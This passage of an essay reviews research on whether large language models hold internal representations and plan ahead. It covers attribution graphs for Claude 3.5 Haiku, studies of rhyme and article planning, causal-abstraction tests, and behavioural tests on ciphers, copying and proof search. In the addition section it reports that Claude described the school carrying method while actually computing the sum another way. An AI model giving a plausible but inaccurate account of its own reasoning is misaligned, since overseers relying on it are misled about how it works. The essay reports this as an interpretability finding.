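The addition network and Othello-GPT consist only of computation and random draws, yet both have internal patterns that carry the relevant information and control the output. The exclusion claim therefore does not hold in general. The evidence against it is strongest for representations. The evidence for abstraction is good in the addition network, which uses the same circles for sums that were not in its training data, but more doubtful in Othello-GPT, which has separate rules for different squares. Neither experiment provides much evidence about reasoning.

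The taxi and orbit studies show that a particular model sometimes lacks a particular representation. They also show that "does it have a world model?" is too crude a question. In the taxi model trained on shortest routes, the taxi's location could be read from the network at most points, but the model's map was badly wrong. The two Othello networks had the same design, but only the one trained on random games consistently treated different move sequences as equivalent when they led to the same board. A network can make nearly perfect predictions on familiar data with or without this consistency.

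We can't assume that chatbots resemble either the successes or the failures. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games about a single board, whereas a language model's training data covers thousands of subjects, some of which appear in only a few documents, so patchy knowledge is more likely. But a large model also has far more weights and more varied data, and variety seems to have helped in both Othello and Manhattan. Chatbots are also harder to examine. Researchers knew that Othello-GPT ought to represent 64 squares and could test each one, but nobody has such a list for a question about the capital of Australia, so researchers first have to find out what the network's internal activity represents.

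## Looking inside large language models

Researchers can train a second program to suggest what a chatbot's internal activity represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such a program to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, arrived at particular words. They then altered the model's internal activity to check the steps they had traced. Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights, so the teams that tested these findings in 2026 used open models, and got mixed results.

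### From neurons to a graph

A single neuron, which is one of the numbers in a network's layers, typically responds to many unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the internal activity that stand for something. In the earlier example about keys and cabinets, the first number minus the third was positive for plural subjects. That difference is a direction, and neither number alone is enough to tell whether the subject is plural.

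A program called a transcoder can find features without any labels. It learns to imitate a layer of neurons in two steps:

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

layer's output ≈ *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *h* is the activity that enters the layer, *z* is a list with one entry per feature, and *f* is a simple non-linear function. Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. The list *z* is very long, but training keeps nearly all its entries at zero for any one input, which tends to give each feature a single recognisable subject. Anthropic's version has 30 million features. Researchers choose a label for a feature, such as "Texas", by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

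Replacing the neurons with the features produces a replacement model that is easier to read. It doesn't match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, so the method can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. With these corrections and patterns held fixed, the direct effects of features on one another add up. If "Texas" has an activity of 3, and each unit raises the feature "say Austin" by 0.5, the link between them has a strength of 1.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of these links, from the prompt to the chosen word, after the researchers remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

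Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or activated groups of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results.

The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases are selected successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not how common those mechanisms are. On the other prompts, the model might have worked in a less orderly way, or the tools might have missed the order that was there.

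### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The attribution graph shows both a shortcut and a two-step route. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate "say Austin".

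Lindsey and colleagues tested the steps separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

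This is a real version of the invented experiment in which setting a country pattern to France changed "Canberra" to "Paris". It supports an explanation at the same level, that the model wrote "Austin" because it represented the state as Texas and the request as one for a capital. The explanation is incomplete because the shortcut also contributed. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention, particularly those that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state, so the pattern isn't a perfectly general slot for "place with a capital". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that earlier work found similar circuits for two-step questions in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google.

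Another experiment is more directly relevant to abstraction. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The central features, for smallness and for opposites, were largely the same in all three languages, while separate features represented the language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. They could also make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, but only by activating the new features at six times their natural strength. The three prompts share no content words, so rules about English words alone can't explain why features taken from an English prompt also work in a Chinese one.

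### A word that isn't in the text yet

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the next line ended with the added word 70% of the time. A poem about moonlight, for instance, then ended with a green meadow instead of a peaceful night.

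The earlier words changed too. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "like", which leads into a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them produced a different transition. So the probability of "like" as the next token depended partly on "rabbit", a word that was not yet in the text and would come several tokens later. These experiments found looking ahead in a working network, where the theorems about next-token prediction had shown only that it was possible.

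However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In 2026, researchers followed up by investigating how common such planning is and where it takes place.

Under Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition, a model plans only if it has a representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows, as it did for the two devices that wrote "an apple" or "a pear". Researchers can look inside a real network to see whether it resembles the device that picked the fruit first.

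The largest model, with 14 billion weights, resembled the device that starts with the fruit. Its features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. Mid-sized models sometimes chose the wrong article, but amplifying their features for the noun often corrected it. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly, through word association. When they froze all the other features, most of the effect disappeared, so it depended mostly on intermediate steps.

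Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen-3 models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the altered model wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models rarely plan a whole line, although the largest sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

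Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method, which they tested on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activity at a single token of a new poem. The second line then usually rhymed with "pain", about as often as the model normally rhymes.

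This result alone doesn't rule out improvisation. Altering the activity at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word the model has to rhyme with, so the rhyme would change even if it had no influence on the second line until the last word. Maar and colleagues got better evidence by taking a finished second line, deleting its last word, removing the first line, and having the model fill the gap. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must already have been leading towards that rhyme. Lines written under the altered rhyme passed this test about as often as normal ones.

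The two teams may disagree because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two sets of words, and this push could have hidden a modest contribution from the words themselves. The teams agree on articles. Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models by changing the noun the model was about to give as its answer.

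*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) investigates where models store the rhyme for a poem's second line. Probes could predict the rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched 63% of second lines to the new rhyme at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes worked there too. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, which remains accessible to them as they write the second. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 75%, but the difference between models is much larger than that uncertainty.

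Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested Anthropic's claim on four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. When he added the features for a rhyme word at the line break, Gemma 2 2B wrote that word as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change to match. He then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the previous line, which set a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so it contained information about the rhyme, but the model didn't use it there.

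| Source | Models | Where a change redirected the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Last word of the first line in all; line break clearly in only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion weights | Last word of the first line; line break in only Gemma-3-27B |
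| Jacopin | Four open models, up to 2.6 billion weights | Just before the rhyme word |

Jacopin describes his result as a boundary condition, not a refutation, which seems right. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that some models prepare a word before they write it, at least over a short distance. Only some models prepare a whole line at the line break. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights doesn't do it and a Gemma model with 9 billion apparently does. None of these teams examined the largest current chatbots or compared models before and after heavy reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that such training encourages planning, because a model does worse when it has to continue from its own badly chosen words.

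### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In the attribution graph, however, one group of features estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another group handles only the last digits, and in effect stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the estimate can be wrong by several units without changing the answer.

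Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active when Claude did the sum in the same conversation as its explanation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in the training text, but learned to add through a separate process that produced a different method. Claude's explanation was plausible but didn't describe how it had done the sum, so asking a model how it reached an answer isn't enough to find out.

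The method differs from school arithmetic, but it is more general than a list of stored sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 because the year is always 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore used the same piece of arithmetic in a reference that looks nothing like a sum. Othello-GPT, by contrast, seemed to need separate rules for the same arrangement on different squares.

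Other research suggests that models do this sort of arithmetic by combining many partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined individual neurons in several open models and found that the ones important for arithmetic followed simple rules. One neuron might respond when a number in the sum falls within a certain range, and then raise the logits of the answers that fit. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them together favour the right one, and they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues called this method a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models used neither a robust general algorithm nor memorised answers.

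The finding counts against the strongest claims about abstraction. A person who can carry a digit can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, but a collection of rules about ranges and last digits may fail outside the cases that training covered. The finding doesn't show that the model has no representations, since the rules work on representations of size and last digit. It also helps explain particular answers, which "arithmetic followed by a draw" does not, by identifying the quantities the network computed to reach 95.

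### When a match counts as an explanation

The Dallas experiment tests whether a two-step algorithm, which finds the state and then its capital, is a causal abstraction of a network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if someone can pair its variables with parts of the network's activity so that changing a variable and changing the paired activity always have matching effects.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the symbols in each pair match, then compares the two results.

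Suppose the symbols are 0s and 1s, and a small network solves the task. One of its neurons computes the first symbol minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. Each outputs 0 if its result would be negative. Both neurons output 0 if the first pair matches, and one outputs 1 if it doesn't. Together, they are therefore a candidate for the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches".

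To test this, a researcher gives the network the pairs 0,0 and 1,0. The first matches and the second differs, so the answer is "no". The researcher then runs the network on a second input that begins with 1,0, copies the values of the two neurons, and puts them into the first run. In the algorithm, changing the variable to "differs" makes the answer "yes", because both pairs now count as different. If the algorithm describes the network, the network must also switch to "yes", even though its input still begins with two identical symbols.

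The test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, a model could also solve the task by adding up all four and saying "yes" if the total is even. No set of questions could separate the two methods, but the adding method has no step that checks whether the first pair matches.

In networks that have learned such a task through training, the variables usually don't line up with particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in one such network, researchers could find the algorithm only after rotating the axes, or reading the activity along new directions that are each a weighted mixture of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable. A stricter version of causal abstraction therefore assigns each variable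 a separate part of the network.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. They also use it to say when an internal state represents something. The state must carry the relevant information, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The first two conditions match the definition of a learned representation used so far. The California swap deliberately produced the kind of error that the third condition requires to be possible. The question was about Dallas, but the internal state stood for California, and the answer was wrong in exactly the way one would expect from that state.

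All of this depends on how freely researchers may pair the algorithm with the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, they can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof needs a few assumptions, which are plausible for real networks. The most important are that every input leaves a different pattern in each layer, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some pattern that would produce it.

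Under those assumptions, a mapping can work like a codebook. It can identify the input from the pattern it left, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and write in a pattern that produces that output. The match is then perfect, but the mapping itself is carrying out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Their task was to complete sentences about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, in which Kristi gives something to someone and the model has to supply "Juana". With a flexible enough mapping, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so the algorithm can't have explained how they did it.

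One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. When Sutter and colleagues used these, they got a nearly perfect match only for the fully trained model, and the match improved during training roughly as the model did. But this restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some of it in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex the mappings may be.

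Another reply is to require the mapping to work on new material. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, as one would expect of a codebook with no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the best way to decide which mappings to allow is to look at how well they generalise and predict. This reply seems more promising, since people hold explanations elsewhere to the same standard.

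*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) weakens the first reply by showing that even simple linear mappings can find variables that a network doesn't use. Suppose a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject as one number, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and uses it only to choose pronouns. It stores whether the subject is singular (−1) or plural (+1) as a second number, and uses that to choose verbs. A researcher who wrongly believes that gender controls the verb treats the sum of the two numbers as a single variable.

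| | Gender | Number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "The woman" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "The man", with the sum copied from "the woman" | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When the researcher copies the sum but leaves gender unchanged, the second number has to rise to +1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap produces the result the researcher predicted, even though the network never uses gender to choose a verb. This happens because the mapping combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

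The same thing happened with a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. Sutter and colleagues looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In the sum 27 + 64, the last digits add to more than 9, so the school method carries a 1. When they replaced the supposed carry variable in this sum with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the model's answer changed from 91 to 81, as the school method predicts. But when they deleted the two directions that the mapping had found, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use this variable to add, though it isn't conclusive, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

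A successful swap therefore needs support from other tests, and the Dallas case has some. Suppressing the features on the two-step route damaged the answer in the expected ways, and the graph had shown links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin before the swap. This support is limited because the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative values, which disturbs the model more than deleting them would. Sutter and colleagues also suspect that programs that search for features could join unrelated directions in the same way. A harder test would apply the Texas and California features, as originally identified, to many other cities and other questions about the two states.

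## Tests of behaviour: unfamiliar rules, unlikely answers and checked proofs

Outsiders can't run experiments like the Texas-California swap inside the strongest commercial models, but they can ask questions where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. A model that only continues those patterns should get these questions wrong, while one that has worked out the rule behind a task should get many of them right.

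### Languages described without examples

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the parrot claim, that word co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns explain everything a model writes. They described invented languages to five models in ordinary English, with no sample sentences. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a Llama 3 model that had only been pretrained, and Qwen3-32B with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per rule at temperature 0.7.

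The first group of tasks tests whether a model just repeats odd material from its prompt. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed pairs of letters that are rare in English but asked for the same kind of story. A third gave the same list, described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. If seeing the list were enough to make a model use the rare pairs, it would use them about equally often in response to the last two prompts. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the complete outputs that were on the list.

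| Model | No list, English story | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 without written reasoning | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| Qwen3 with written reasoning | 0.03% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The 8% is low only because that model reasons in English before it writes the story, and without the reasoning the figure is 63%. So the list alone had a small effect and the instruction a large one, except in Llama 3, where the last two columns don't differ reliably.

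In the second group, the models had to put an irrelevant second verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. English verbs that occur close together are usually related, so this rule goes against the patterns in the training text. All five models chose less similar verbs under the stricter rule, but marked fewer verbs correctly.

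The third group consists of translations with an answer key. In one task, the suffixes "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, but in the second language "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A translator who copies "-qw" turns the past into the future. The task has about 15 such constraints. A harder task has about 17, and its sentences consist mainly of digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt.

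On the easier task, all five models came closer to the key than random strings did, but a model could probably do that by copying endings from its prompt. Copying can't help with the harder task, where the models' scores differed widely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with written reasoning also matched the key exactly in some translations.

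Those exact matches are the most convincing result. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated passages. An n-gram model that used counts from those collections gave a correct next token for one of 12 prompts. Qwen3 and GPT-4o were trained on other data, so the search doesn't rule out every source, but the models are unlikely to have stored answers in a language invented for the experiment.

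The two Qwen3 results also show that the success came from written reasoning. With the same weights, the model scored at most 0.06 on the hardest task without written reasoning and 0.65 with it. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems would lead us to expect this, since a model that writes down intermediate steps can apply 17 constraints one after another.

Zimmerman and colleagues call their result an existence proof that some outputs need an explanation in terms of what the instructions mean. They call this "meaning-mediated abstraction". They don't claim human-like understanding or even reasoning, and their tests can't identify the internal patterns involved. An existence proof needs only one clear case, so the failures of Llama 3 and OLMo-2 don't undermine it, though they are evidence against any general claim that language models can follow such rules.

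Following a described rule is also different from working one out. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that popular language models did worse than simple language-model baselines on small, randomly generated languages. Akyürek and colleagues' transformers had done well on similar problems, but they had been trained only on such problems.

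### When the right answer is an unlikely text

The reductive view has also helped researchers predict a failure that few users would have guessed. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models spend most of their training predicting internet text, they should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. The researchers also expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

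One test used the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to decode. McCoy and colleagues encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each shift. GPT-4 decoded the shift-13 version perfectly, but its answer for the shift-12 version was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

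| Task for GPT-4 | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Likely answer or unlikely answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer or unlikely answer | 97% or 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant or rare variant | 42% or 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely input or unlikely input | 21% or 11% |

The likelihood of an answer can affect whether a network gets it right, even when a task has only one right answer. Suppose a network decodes a word imperfectly, so that the letters favour the right word over a rival by 20 to 1. If both words are equally likely in that sentence, the right one gets a probability of about 95%. If the rival is 100 times more likely there, the odds become 20 to 100, and the right word gets about 17%. With perfect decoding, the rival's likelihood wouldn't matter, so the size of the effect depends on how much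 doubt the decoding leaves.

This is a success for the reductive view. Anyone who thought of GPT-4 as a decoder of ciphers would have had no reason to expect the drop from 51% to 13%. But the prediction came from knowing what the network had trained on, not from the phrase "logic and randomness", which fits a perfect decoder equally well. GPT-4 must also have been extracting some information from the cipher to get 13% of the unlikely answers right, because a system that wrote only likely sentences would almost never have produced them.

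The 2023 figures are out of date, but the effect persisted in a later model. In the follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning before reaching an unlikely answer. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But the gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

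Later reasoning models do better still on rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 possible shifts on seven-letter words. With a short instruction, OpenAI's o3-mini got 98.4% right at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. However, all the answers were letter strings common in training text, so this test doesn't show how well the models do when the answer is unlikely. Letter counting, another task on which GPT-4 had done poorly, shows a similar improvement. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), the pooled accuracy of six models rose from 80.3% without written reasoning to 99.3% with a lot of it.

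Current models still fail at some very simple tasks, and researchers have found the cause of one of these failures. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of just two different symbols, all of which fitted easily in the models' context windows. All three models miscopied a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%.

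Wen and colleagues suspected that the models copy a string by finding an earlier stretch that matches the last few symbols they wrote and repeating whatever came next, rather than by keeping track of their place. In the string 01011, "01" occurs twice, followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second. A model that matches only two symbols can't determine which occurrence to continue from. To test the idea, the researchers repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long and then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the exact repetitions survived.

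A general preference for likely text could produce the same trend, because a flipped symbol breaks a regular pattern and is therefore unlikely. Two other findings support the more specific explanation. The networks' attention often went to similar-looking stretches instead of the right position. When Wen and colleagues trained small transformers in which every token had a row and a column number, one-layer versions copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the length of the training strings. The explanation that predicted the networks' failure was a hypothesis about the procedure they had learned.

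Familiar patterns can also mislead a model on problems that seem to require reasoning. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight recent models 50 textbook exercises in probability and 20 counterintuitive problems, with and without written reasoning. The models averaged 0.96 on the first set and 0.59 on the second, where ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 0.84. Some of the difference may be because the counterintuitive problems were harder.

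One problem gives clearer evidence because a model that follows the old pattern would give a particular wrong answer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car, and the contestant does better by switching. In Avena and colleagues' version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a very valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, again avoids the car and opens a door with the ordinary sheep. The host had to do this if the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, but would have done it only half the time if that door hides the car. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should keep it. Several models advised switching, the correct answer to the original puzzle.

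The researchers read this as evidence that current models aren't yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. It is good evidence that the models reason unreliably, but 20 problems can't show that they don't reason at all, and the best model solved most of the problems. People fall for many of these problems too, which is why the researchers chose them.

Frequency in the training text doesn't explain all such errors either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on findings from social science, some of them counterintuitive. The number of citations made no significant difference to accuracy, though models that recited what they had read should have done better on famous findings. Accuracy was only 39% on one of the most widely cited experiments in behavioural economics, in which more parents arrived late after daycare centres began fining them for it. Here the models seem to have given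 the intuitive answer more weight than the documented one.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains mistakes by comparing the network with an ideal one that solves the task perfectly. Small numerical deviations from the ideal build up as the task gets more complex, and the network writes a wrong token once they pass a threshold. The paper fitted a two-parameter formula based on this account to accuracy on eight kinds of task, using three models and about 200,000 prompts, and the fit was good in almost all cases. The account is reductive, but it assumes that the network is carrying out something very close to a correct procedure.

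### Chance and a checker

Mathematics allows a different kind of test, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release.

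In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI*, most problems got a single prompt. As Liu notes, about half of the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared, and OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen within days.

Drawing tokens blindly and having a program throw out the failures would eventually produce correct proofs, as a defender of "logic and randomness" might point out, but it would take far too long to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that blind draws produce one given text of 1,000 tokens is 1 in 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. A theorem has many valid proofs, but even if ten different tokens would do equally well at each of the 1,000 places, giving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ valid proofs, the probability of hitting any of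 them would still be about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁹. A trillion trillion attempts would raise it to about 10⁻³⁶⁷⁵.

Now suppose that a trained model finds a proof in 1% of its attempts. The probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which for 100 attempts at 1% is about 63%. Here chance and the checker do useful work, since they turn a model that usually fails into a system that usually succeeds. But they start from 1%, and it was the network that raised the probability from 10⁻³⁶⁹⁹ to that level. To reach 1% over 1,000 tokens, it has to give an average of about 99.5% of the probability at each step to tokens that keep the proof on course.

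OpenAI's 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%. This isn't a success rate per draw, because "progress" is less than a solution and a model may write and discard many drafts after a single prompt. It is still far higher than blind draws could achieve.

### What repeated sampling adds

Researchers can measure the two contributions separately by comparing how often a model produces a correct answer with how often a system picks it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) did this with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights on a collection of competition problems. The model answered 82.9% of the problems correctly at least once when given 100 samples per problem, and 98.44% when given 10,000. A few of the extra successes may be lucky guesses, because the answers are often just numbers.

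The samples help only if something can recognise the right one. Without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stopped improving after about 100 samples. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Sixteen samples will contain the right answer about 97% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of samples grows.

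*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same gap on 441 hard geometry problems. A single sample was right 24% of the time. At least one of eight samples was right for 60% of the problems, and at least one of 16 for 69%. A method that used a second trained model to help choose an answer got about 38% right with either eight or 16 samples, so the extra samples barely helped.

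These figures also show that the model's chance of success varied between problems. If it had a 24% chance on every problem, at least one of 16 independent samples would be correct for about 99% of problems. The actual figure was 69%, so the model must have had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others. A random number generator works the same way on every problem, so the difference has to come from the problems and the network.

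A model may even be able to predict, to some extent, which problems it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 100 mathematical conjectures before trying. The estimates were badly wrong as probabilities but useful for ranking the conjectures, which would not have been possible if success were pure luck. The evidence is limited because the model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher. The researchers also had to cut the list to 87, and some of those had similar proofs.

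### Search that keeps its improvements

A checker is much more useful when it can reward partial success. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to short programs, and an automatic scorer measures each result. The system keeps the best programs, and the model proposes further changes to them. Liu says that in such systems "the model proposes and a program scores", and that they work best when the goal is a number that a computer can calculate.

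Suppose a construction needs ten improvements, and each proposal has a 1% chance of making the next one. If the scorer accepted only the finished construction, the model would have to make all ten at once, with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the scorer can detect each improvement and the system keeps it, each takes about 100 proposals on average, and the whole construction takes about 1,000. A long proof can be built the same way, because Lean can check one small result at a time and later steps can use it. The calculation for a single draw of 1,000 tokens therefore underestimates the chance that a search succeeds, and a 17-million-line proof doesn't have to come out right in one attempt.

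But the search needs proposals with a reasonable chance of helping. If one particular improvement took 20 tokens, drawing tokens blindly would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Allowing for other wordings and other improvements would raise the probability, but it would remain far below 1%.

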